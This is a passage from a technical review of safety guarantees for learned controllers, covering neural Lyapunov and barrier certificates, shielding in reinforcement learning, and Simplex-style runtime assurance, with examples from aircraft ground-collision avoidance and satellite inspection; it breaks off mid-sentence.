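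In the hand example, $\rho$ is 3. Together, the plant model, controller and certificate form one function, which the verifier bounds by branch and bound, as it would any network. A tool built for open-loop properties can therefore prove closed-loop properties too. For continuous time, the program must also bound the slope of $V$ and show that the plant never moves outwards through a face of the box while $V$ is at or below its limit.

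One of the tutorial's examples has two state variables, each between −2 and 2, and requires $V$ to fall by 10% per step, with a tolerance of one millionth:

$$V(g(x)) < 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}.$$

The tolerance deals with a difficulty at the equilibrium. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, points out that the margin by which $V$ decreases vanishes there, so even a tiny approximation error can break the inequality. But the tolerance also weakens the theorem. Applying the inequality repeatedly brings $V$ down to about $10^{-5}$ and no further, so the proof shows that the state ends up near the equilibrium, not that it converges to it. That is enough for most machines. (This simplified example also leaves out the check that the state stays in the box.)

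The same arithmetic applies to disturbances. If wind can add at most $\nu$ to $V$ at each step, the set of states with $V \le \rho$ is still invariant as long as $\nu \le \kappa\rho$ and the next state stays in the box.

Li and colleagues also warn that training on counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen starting network and can produce a result that is hard to verify. They instead penalise the verifier's bounds during training, much as interval-bound training does for image classifiers. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

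### The largest systems proved

The standard benchmarks are small. In the cersyve set of VNN-COMP 2026, verification tools check whether learned safety certificates hold across the whole state space of control tasks with two to six state variables. Ladner and colleagues describe a Lyapunov benchmark built on the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables.

The largest Lyapunov proof among recent results, in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), is for a system with ten state variables. The tool learns a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function $V$ and divides the box of states into regions where $V$ is linear. It therefore needs to check only the corners of a region to show that $V$ is positive there. When it checks that $V$ decreases, it can treat the gradient of $V$ as constant within the region, so the only nonlinear functions left are those in the plant's equations.

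The division also makes training more efficient, because the tool can return a counterexample from every faulty region. In one early round on the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable test, it found 221 counterexamples in about 12 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each stopped after finding one.

The ten-variable system models an epidemic spreading through a network and has no controller. The whole loop took 77 seconds. The largest system with a neural controller in the same tests was a two-joint robot arm, described by two angles and two speeds, for which the loop took 3,194 seconds, or about 53 minutes. The tool checked the arm's finished certificate in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both failed to finish within an hour. The arm's controller was trained beforehand because Hyperlyve cannot yet train a controller and certificate together.

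Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a certificate is co-NP-complete, so finding a counterexample is as hard in the worst case as it is for an ordinary ReLU network property.

### Certificates that prove too little

A valid certificate can be almost useless if the region it covers is tiny. Yarbrough and colleagues ran a competing method, from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), on the robot arm. It certified "an infinitesimal domain" in two runs and produced no certificate in the others. The 2025 paper explains why large regions are hard to learn. As the number of variables grows, the region of attraction fills a vanishing share of the box from which training states are drawn, so randomly chosen states almost always fall outside it. The method uses the certificate learned so far to guide its sampling, and enlarges the box during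 training.

The reported share of the box also needs careful reading. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the certified invariant region for a ring of connected units with one variable each fills 86.88% of the box for two units but only 0.85% for eight. Much of this drop is due to geometry, since the largest ball that fits in a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions and 1.6% in eight. A reviewer learns more from limits in physical units, such as how far a joint may be from its rest position and how fast it may be moving.

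For the robot arm, the box allows angles up to 22.5 degrees from equilibrium and speeds up to 22.5 degrees per second. The inequalities guarantee convergence only from states in the box whose value of $V$ is low enough that the arm stays inside it. An arm at the angle limit that is still moving outwards leaves the box at once, as the state 1.5 did in the hand example.

Relying on a learned plant model also weakens a proof. The quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP replaces the true equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, to remove the sines and cosines that many verifiers cannot handle. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but the resulting proof applies only to the approximate dynamics. To extend it to the true equations, an engineer would need a proved bound on the network's error throughout the box, and could then treat that error as a disturbance.

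### When the loss is the proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step. Like interval-bound training, their method computes the loss from guaranteed bounds over whole sets of states. It penalises the lowest possible value of $B$ on the unsafe set, the highest on the initial set, and the highest possible rate of change wherever $B$ might be zero. The set where $B$ might be zero changes with the weights, so the program encloses it again each round by splitting the state space and discarding pieces where $B$ cannot be zero. Once the total loss reaches zero, all three barrier conditions hold and training stops.

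The method succeeded in every run on 13 systems with two to nine variables, using ten random starting networks for each system. On a linear system with eight variables, training took 1.0 second on average. FOSSIL, an established tool that uses the counterexample loop, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. FOSSIL was faster on a two-variable system with exponential terms, taking 0.1 seconds while the new method took 19.0.

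The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each system, and no architecture was best on every system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared three architectures on three systems. The simplest, which had no nonlinear layer, succeeded in every run on a linear system with four variables, while the deepest succeeded in at most half. On the exponential system, the simplest network never reached zero loss within 10,000 training passes, while the deepest succeeded in up to 90% of runs, depending on how finely the program split the state space.

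When a run never converges, the designer can't tell whether the system is unsafe, the network is too simple to express a valid certificate, or the bounds are too loose. A counterexample from a verifier at least identifies a state to examine. The form of the plant's equations affected the time taken more than the number of variables did. For example, a nonlinear system with nine variables took only 1.1 seconds.

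### Checking the certificate during operation

If an offline proof takes too long, an onboard computer can check the certificate during operation, at the states the plant is about to reach. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) observe in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that a plant visits only a tiny part of its state space. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables has a trillion points, but a single path through it might need only about 100.

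The plant's future path is uncertain, so the monitor computes a region containing every state the plant could reach within a chosen time. This requires a plant model and limits on the control inputs, but no access to the controller. If the region overlaps the unsafe set, the monitor finds the nearby part of the certificate's boundary and checks the barrier conditions there. If a condition fails, the monitor raises a warning or triggers a fail-safe response.

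The test case is a satellite approaching another in orbit, with three position and three velocity variables. An offline verifier proved a certificate with two layers of eight units in 50 seconds, but had not finished checking one with eight layers of 16 units after two hours. The monitor found violations of the larger certificate in 5 of 323 simulated runs when predicting four seconds ahead, and in 164 when predicting 20 seconds ahead. It raised no warnings for the certificates that had passed the offline check. A violation means that the certificate no longer proves that the satellite will stay in its safe region, although the satellite may still stay there.

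The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, and the control interval was 100 milliseconds. But the monitor's guarantee requires every check to finish on time, so a designer also needs to know the worst-case time. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary, where the monitor may have to examine many regions. If the satellite is already close to leaving the invariant set, the fail-safe response may also come too late.

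## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A certificate applies to one controller, so a retrained controller needs a new proof. A shield blocks or replaces the unsafe actions of any controller, so the controller itself needs no analysis. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea from ordinary software into reinforcement learning, and later work builds on its construction.

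### Solving the safety game

The designer first writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its operator $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". For a tank that must stay between levels 1 and 9, the rule is $G(1 \le \text{level} \le 9)$. Rules can also concern the order of events. In Alshiekh and colleagues' own tank example, a valve that closes must stay closed for at least three seconds to limit wear:

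$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big).$$

A program turns the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks whatever the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve closed.

Next, the designer builds an abstraction, a finite model of the environment. It needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must otherwise include everything the real environment might do. In the simple tank, an open valve raises the level by 1 or 2 per step, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1.

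The automaton and the abstraction define a two-player game. At each step the controller picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken. To solve the game, a program starts with every state that satisfies the rule and deletes those in which every action could lead out of the set. It repeats this until no more states can be deleted. The remaining states are the winning region, the largest invariant set that any controller could maintain in this model. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

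For the tank, the shield allows opening the valve at levels 1 to 7, because the water could reach 10 from level 8 but at most 9 from level 7. The shield allows closing the valve at levels 2 to 9, because the tank might run dry at level 1. Every level from 1 to 9 has at least one allowed action, so the program deletes nothing.

If each choice lasts for two steps, the state must also record whether the valve is halfway through a choice. This makes 27 states: nine levels at which the controller is free to choose, nine halfway through an opening and nine halfway through a closing. The program deletes three. Halfway through an opening at level 8 or 9, the next step could take the water to 10 or above, and halfway through a closing at level 1, it could take the water to 0. All three states satisfy the rule, but the controller can no longer act to prevent a violation at the next step.

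These deletions restrict earlier choices. Opening at level 6 could lead to level 8 with a step still to go, so the shield allows opening only at levels 1 to 5. Closing at level 2 could lead to level 1 with a step still to go, so the shield allows closing only at level 3 or above. A monitor that checked only one step ahead would allow opening at level 7 and would detect the danger too late to stop the overflow.

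In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a tank holds 100 litres and its valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The shield never opens the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. The program computed the shield in less than a second from a game with 602 states.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle a changing list. A post-posed shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe, so it works with any controller, including a finished one that nobody can modify. The controller can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

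Both kinds can operate during training, when a learning agent is most likely to do something dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this in several small simulations. In one, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in order, without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In another, it shared a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. The shields for these took 2 and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively. A third shield, also computed in 2 seconds, kept a simulated car from hitting walls. Its only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

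The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, partly because they learned from both the rejected action and its replacement. The details of the shield affected what they learned, though. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best route.

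The most complex test was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's score. However, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield took the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would need reliable sensors for all three.

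### Allowing a small probability of failure

A shield of this kind blocks any action that could possibly lead to a violation, however unlikely. If a robot's wheels can always slip, that may rule out almost everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare actions by risk. For each action they compute the probability of an eventual violation, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. If $r(a)$ is this risk and $r^*$ is the risk of the safest action, the shield allows $a$ when

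$$\delta \cdot r(a) \le r^*$$

for a chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. If the safest action carries no risk at all, any positive $\delta$ still blocks every action that carries some.

Jansen and colleagues calculate the risks from a probabilistic model, which they keep small by leaving out whatever affects only the score. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the model has to include the ghosts' positions but can leave out which pellets remain. In their experiments, the reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

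A limit on each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose a shield allows any action with a risk of at most 1%, and the controller takes 100 actions that each carry a 1% risk. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one violation is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A reviewer who reads "threshold 0.01" in a safety case should ask whether it applies to one decision or to the whole mission.

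*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can keep the total risk below a limit without ever interfering with a controller that already does so. In the paper's counterexample, a coin flip sends the plant to the left or the right. Each side offers one harmless action and one fatal action, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A controller that takes the fatal action only on the left meets the limit, as does one that takes it only on the right, but a controller that takes it on both sides always fails. The shield receives only what happened on the side the plant reached, so it cannot distinguish these controllers. To stop the third, it has to interfere with one of the first two.

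Designers therefore have to compromise. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths the plant did not take. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their tests it allowed only the actions that a classical shield would. Their optimistic shield assumes the best about those paths and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. They also build shields step by step from logs of past behaviour. These shields meet the limit from the start and gradually allow more actions, although they may need very large logs. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each state a risk allowance and requires the controller to stay within it on average, which also guarantees that the overall limit is met.

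All these guarantees depend on the model's probabilities, which are usually estimated from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each probability with an interval and can compute the shield for the worst values in it, which protects against estimation errors. When no action meets the threshold, the shield allows only actions nearly as safe as the safest one available. This fallback is sensible, but a safety case must include how often it happens.

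Shielding has been hard to put into practice because few people who train controllers also know how to build formal models. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents Tempestpy, a Python library that computes a shield from a model, a safety property and a threshold, and attaches it to standard training software. The paper also provides grid environments that generate their own models. In one, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. The shielded agent fell in only a few times with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, whereas the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training, even after it had learned to reach the goal reasonably well. In another, the model treats a second agent as an adversary, so the guarantee holds whatever that agent does. Tempestpy stores every state of the model individually, which limits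 it to small problems. Users also still have to write the model themselves for anything other than these grids.

### Continuous and hidden states

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a shield for a real vehicle needs them divided into a grid of cells, as in Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of HCAS. In the game, the environment picks the next cell from all those the plant could reach under any allowed disturbance.

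Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, use such a grid for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They compute one shield per obstacle and combine the relevant ones during operation, keeping only the actions that all of them allow. Computing a shield in advance for every combination of 20 possible obstacles would mean solving over a million games. Combining shields can leave a state with no allowed action, for instance if one obstacle rules out everything but a left turn and another everything but a right turn. The program deletes such states, and any actions that could lead to them, until every remaining state has an allowed action.

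Obstacles may also lie beyond the range of the sensors. The shield treats all unseen space as unsafe, so the robot can always stay within the area it has already observed. The robot had no collisions in the tests. Preparation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Updating was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. These update times may be short enough for a slow robot, but ACAS Xu has to issue an advisory every second.

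Shielding is harder when the controller doesn't know exactly which state the plant is in. The shield then has to track the set of all states consistent with the observations so far, and allow only actions that are safe in every one of them. A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of states. A small maze with 101 states has about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$, although most of them never occur.

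In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a maze, and compute a shield for each. The combined shield allows an action only if every part's shield allows it. The method is sound as long as the parts cover all states and each part also includes the states just across its border. The table gives some of their synthesis times in seconds.

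| Task | States in the full model | Single shield | Combined shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps | 101 | 598 | 55 |
| Larger maze | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Largest maze | 401 | timed out | 1,605 |
| Rover that must refuel | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Rover on a larger grid | 4,609 | timed out | 860 |
| Escape from a faster robot | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Interception of a robot | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 |

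The number of states is a poor guide to the time required. The 257-state maze took four times as long as the 10,368-state escape task, probably because the agent in the maze observes almost nothing except whether it has hit a trap or found the exit. Carr and colleagues say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. But in the table, the largest model solved with combined shields is only about five times the size of the largest solved with a single shield. All of these models are far smaller than the ACAS Xu table, which has 120 million grid points.

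### When no shield exists

Sometimes the program deletes every state, which means no controller can guarantee that the rule holds. In the tank example, a shield exists if each choice lasts three steps but not if it lasts four. With four steps, the program first deletes levels 2 to 4, because an open valve could overflow the tank and a closed one could empty it. It then deletes levels 5 to 8, where opening the valve could overflow the tank and closing it could bring the water down to one of the deleted levels. Finally, it deletes levels 1 and 9, because their only remaining actions could lead to levels 5 to 8.

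For a larger specification, learning only that no shield exists doesn't help the designer much. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of environment moves that defeats every possible controller. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ at each step and the controller answers with a whole number $y$. If $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be above 1. If $x$ is 2 or more, the current $y$ must be below $x$. Each requirement can be met on its own, but if the environment plays 1 and then 2, no whole number works for the second $y$, because it must be strictly between 1 and 2.

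To find this sequence, the program writes out the specification for a fixed number of steps $k$ and asks a solver whether

$$\exists\, x_0, \ldots, x_{k-1}\ \ \forall\, y_0, \ldots, y_{k-1}:\quad \text{the specification fails}.$$

The answer is no for one step and yes for two, with 1 and 2 as the values of $x$. The explanation also suggests allowing $y$ to be a fraction, which removes the conflict because the controller can then always choose 1.5. Some specifications fail only against an environment that adapts to the controller's moves, and for these the program looks for a strategy instead of a fixed sequence.

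### When the abstraction is wrong

A shield's safety proof holds only for the transitions included in the abstraction. If an open valve can sometimes raise the tank level by 3 but the abstraction omits this, the shield will still allow opening the valve at level 7, and the tank can overflow. For a shield that rules out all risk, the abstraction must include every possible transition, though its probabilities need not be correct.

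In the original construction, the shield allows every action once the environment does something that the abstraction ruled out. The game counts as won at that point, because the controller only has to be correct in environments that match the model. This is reasonable as a mathematical definition, but a designer has to add an alarm and a response, such as switching to a backup controller.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, show how a shield can fail when its specification makes a wrong assumption, and try to repair the specification automatically. Their first test case is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, the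 two requirements contradicted each other and the shield had no action it could allow. A static shield that let the agent act freely in such states complied with the rules in every training run but in none of the later tests.

The system detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and uses a logic-based learning program to weaken the specification. In the repaired version, high water requires pumping only if there is no methane. With the new shield, the agent complied in every test. In a version of Seaquest where oxygen began to run out twice as fast below a certain level, compliance was 100% with repair and 0% with a fixed shield computed from the original specification.

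However, these figures measure compliance with the repaired rules, and the repaired pump rule lets the water rise while methane is present. That is probably the right choice for a mine, but it prioritizes one hazard over another, so in a certified system a person should approve it in advance. The repair also starts only after the assumption has failed, and although the agent can pause during the repair, the water continues to rise, or an aircraft continues to fly.

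### Shields that stop all progress

A shielded controller can stay safe and still get stuck. Alamdari and colleagues tested a simulated taxi with a wall in its path that had not been there in training. The network kept proposing to drive through the wall, and the shield kept substituting another legal move, so the taxi stayed stuck. The controller they synthesised from the decision tree got past the wall because the synthesis could use the whole tree and steer towards areas where the tree's output was more certain. A shield that receives only one proposed action at a time lacks the information to do this.

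Designers can add a liveness requirement, under which something good must keep happening, such as high water in the mine eventually clearing. Georgescu and colleagues' shield blocks actions that would make this impossible, but it does not force the agent to make progress. An agent could put off pumping forever, as long as it always remained able to pump later. Because the pump can never run if methane never clears, Georgescu and colleagues also had to assume that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring.

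### Agents that depend on the shield

Training with a shield can produce a controller that is unsafe without one, so the shield has to stay on after training. Under a preemptive shield, the agent never tries the blocked actions, so it never learns that they are bad. Under a post-posed shield, the agent can propose an unsafe action, which the shield then replaces. If the agent receives the reward earned by the replacement, it has no incentive to avoid unsafe proposals, and they can become part of its best policy. Penalising them helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still include them.

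In the mine-pump tests, the repaired shield overrode the controller in 19% of steps. The controller and the shield should not be counted as two independent layers of protection in this system, because a shield failure would expose a controller that needs correcting about once every five steps. A safety case should report the override rate, which is easy to record, along with how often the controller breaks the rule in simulation with the shield switched off.

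## Supervising an unverified controller with a verified backup

To compute a shield, a program must work out which actions are safe in every state of a finite model. Runtime assurance requires less, because engineers only have to verify one backup controller and the monitor that triggers it, however complex the unverified controller is.

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces it to engineers who wanted to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the systems were running.

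The backup can be far less capable than the controller it replaces. It only has to keep the plant safe or return it to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) points out. For a delivery robot, that may just mean stopping. As with a shield, engineers need not repeat the proof when the unverified controller changes, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021). But the paper warns that engineers still need some confidence in the unverified controller, even with runtime assurance.

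### The last safe moment to switch

A plant can satisfy every safety rule even when a violation is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to compare the state with the backup's safe set $S_b$, which contains no unsafe states and is invariant when the backup is in control.

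Suppose the monitor checks the plant every $T$ seconds. Let $R(x, u, T)$ be the set of all states that the plant could enter before the next check if it starts at $x$ and carries out the unverified controller's action $u$, under any allowed disturbance. The monitor allows $u$ only if

$$R(x, u, T) \subseteq S_b.$$

A plant that starts in $S_b$ therefore never leaves it. If the action passes the check, the plant stays in $S_b$ until the next check. If the action fails, the backup takes over and keeps the plant in $S_b$, because $S_b$ is invariant under the backup.

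Take a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle. The monitor checks it every 0.5 seconds, the unverified controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates until the next check. It covers

$$10 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 5.25 \text{ m}$$

and reaches 11 m/s. Braking from that speed takes $11^2/(2 \times 5) = 12.1$ m, so the vehicle needs 17.35 m in total. If the obstacle is any closer, the monitor must switch now.

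Braking immediately would take 10 m. The other 7.35 m comes from letting the unverified controller act for another half second. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the total falls to 11.4 m.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The vehicle then needs 15.1 m to brake and 20.4 m in total. If the obstacle is 17.5 m away, the monitor still allows the vehicle to accelerate. Half a second later, the backup takes over, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.8 m/s. The monitor and the backup both worked as designed, and the proof is correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the vehicle can achieve on the wet road.

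### Computing the safe set in advance or during operation

The stopping-distance formula describes this vehicle's safe set exactly, so the monitor only has to evaluate the formula. Most plants are more complex, and for these the monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that the plant stays safe. This avoids storing a safe set, but the simulation has to finish before the next action is due.

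Black-box Simplex extends this idea to unverified backups. The computer always keeps one checked sequence of commands, such as "brake until stationary". When the unverified controller proposes an action, the backup proposes a sequence to follow it, and the monitor checks the two together. If they pass, the plant carries out the action and the computer stores the new sequence. Otherwise, the plant follows the old sequence. Each sequence has to end in a state where the plant can safely remain.

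*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that these designs also use the stored sequence if a check runs out of time. The designs allow the unverified controller more freedom than a precomputed safe set would, but may miss deadlines on a small onboard computer.

While the backup is in control, Neural Simplex also retrains the neural network on the situation that triggered the switch, so the monitor should need to intervene less often. The safety argument doesn't depend on whether the retraining works, because the monitor and backup stay the same.

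### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The most successful fielded example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises a human. It takes over when a fighter pilot is about to fly into the ground, often after losing consciousness in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

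The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with stored terrain data. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, according to Edwards AFB, the California air base where engineers tested the system. The pilot can override it.

In May 2016, an F-16 student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

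Two more F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada in 2020. In Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the Air Force Safety Center says both woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery, but their own actions would have come too late.

By April 2022, the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to the Safety Center figures in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the 12 F-16s carried 13 pilots. The F-22 figure is less certain, because Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* treats only one of those cases as completely confirmed. The total may have risen since 2022, and the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving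 automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

These saves are strong evidence that the design works in service, but they don't give a failure rate, because the count leaves out needless recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent. Avoiding collisions with the ground is also unusually well suited to runtime assurance, because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and the same manoeuvre works almost everywhere.

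Needless recoveries are a problem because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's combat aircraft, requires the system not to interfere during low-level flight, weapons delivery and close formation, so it waits until the last instant to take over. Switching earlier would leave more margin for error but interrupt more flights that were never in danger, and pilots might then turn the system off.

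The US Navy's backup system for older F/A-18s warns the pilot first and recovers the aircraft only if the pilot fails to respond. It can steer but cannot change the engine power, because these aircraft have manual throttles. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 32 flights to test the system's logic, 16 to look for false warnings and recoveries, and 16 to test its full performance. The system met or exceeded its modelled performance at 177 test points, and the Navy planned to start fielding it in early 2026.

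Testing a backup can still be harder than installing it. In Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System*, the Navy's programme manager says installation is not difficult, but asks "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". The Navy has since decided to install the system, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### A standard and a flight test with a neural network

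F3269 is a standard practice for runtime assurance in aircraft. The standards organisation ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened its scope in 2021. It describes an architecture in which a monitor and a switch limit the behaviour of a complex function, with one or more recovery functions that can take over. The standard gives applicants and regulators a shared set of parts and requirements, but the applicant still has to show that the recovery function works from every state in which the monitor might switch to it.

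Collins Aerospace has flight-tested a collision-avoidance neural network under runtime assurance. Such a test can show that the network, monitor and backup work together on a real aircraft, with its sensors and delays, but it cannot demonstrate an extremely low failure rate. The case for safety still has to rest on the proof about the monitor and backup.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

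Switching to full braking is excessive if slightly less acceleration would be enough. A barrier-function filter changes the proposed action as little as possible. It uses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states, the opposite sign from the barrier certificates described earlier. For a plant with $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, define the filter by an optimisation problem that the computer solves at every step:

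$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h_i(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h_i(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed action, $\mathcal{U}$ contains the actions the actuators can deliver, each $h_i$ represents one safety rule, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first term of the constraint is the rate at which $h_i$ changes. The constraint lets $h_i$ fall, but only slowly when it is near zero and not at all once it reaches zero.

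For the vehicle with good brakes, let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle and $v$ the speed. Braking takes $v^2/10$ metres, so we can choose $h = d - v^2/10$, the distance left over after stopping. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the constraint becomes

$$u \le \frac{5h}{v} - 5.$$

At 10 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, $h$ is 20 and the limit is 5 m/s², so the proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² passes unchanged. At 20 m the limit is zero, and the vehicle holds its speed. At 15 m it has to brake at 2.5 m/s². The switching monitor would allow full acceleration at 20 m, then brake as hard as possible later. (The formula assumes that the filter updates continuously. A filter that updates every half second needs an extra margin.)

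On the wet road, the constraint requires braking at 5 m/s² as $h$ approaches zero, but the brakes deliver only 4, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Jäger and colleagues note that conflicting safety rules can also make the problem unsolvable. The problem is quick to solve only if the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as $u$ does above. For other plants, it is hard to guarantee an answer in time.

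### Filters and backups for spacecraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory combined filtering and switching in its Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning steer one satellite around another to inspect it. The runtime assurance system enforces 14 constraints at once, including ones that prevent collisions, limit speed near the other satellite, manage temperature and battery charge, and keep sensitive sensors from pointing at the Sun.

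The filter cannot enforce the limit on fuel use, because the team could not express it as a barrier function. A satellite that has reached the limit cannot correct its course without exceeding it, so the system has to switch to a backup before then. An elliptical path around the other satellite is a good destination, because staying on it takes no fuel and carries no risk of collision.

Another rule covers the loss of the backup. If the thrusters fail, the satellite's natural motion must not lead to a collision for an extended period. The rule is demanding, but without it the safety argument would depend on working thrusters.

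Human operators can rank the constraints, change their limits and turn some off. This is useful when a mission changes, but a proof covers only the constraints and limits it was written for. So a safety case would need to restrict the settings operators can choose.

Hobbs and colleagues tested the programme's algorithms in simulation and in a laboratory where drones fly like satellites, but not in orbit. With researchers at Stanford, the team also proved directly that a neural network for a simpler, two-dimensional docking task always docks at a safe speed when it starts within a bounded region. They regard this as close to the limit of current network verification, so they use runtime assurance for the harder inspection task.

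### Handing control back

The monitor also has to detect when the emergency is over. If it hands control back too early, the unverified controller may cause the same emergency again. Alternating between two controllers can also make a plant unstable even if each controller stabilizes it alone, because each may reduce its own Lyapunov function while raising the other's.

The simplest remedy is a minimum waiting time. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2025), the backup keeps control for at least a time $T_d$, after which the monitor hands control back only if the state predicted for the next step lies in the backup's safe set. But a fixed wait has to be long enough for slow recoveries, so it is longer than necessary for faster ones.

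Their 2026 design uses the state instead of a clock. The backup has a Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^{\mathsf T} P x$ and a proved region of stability $V(x) \le c$. The monitor returns control when

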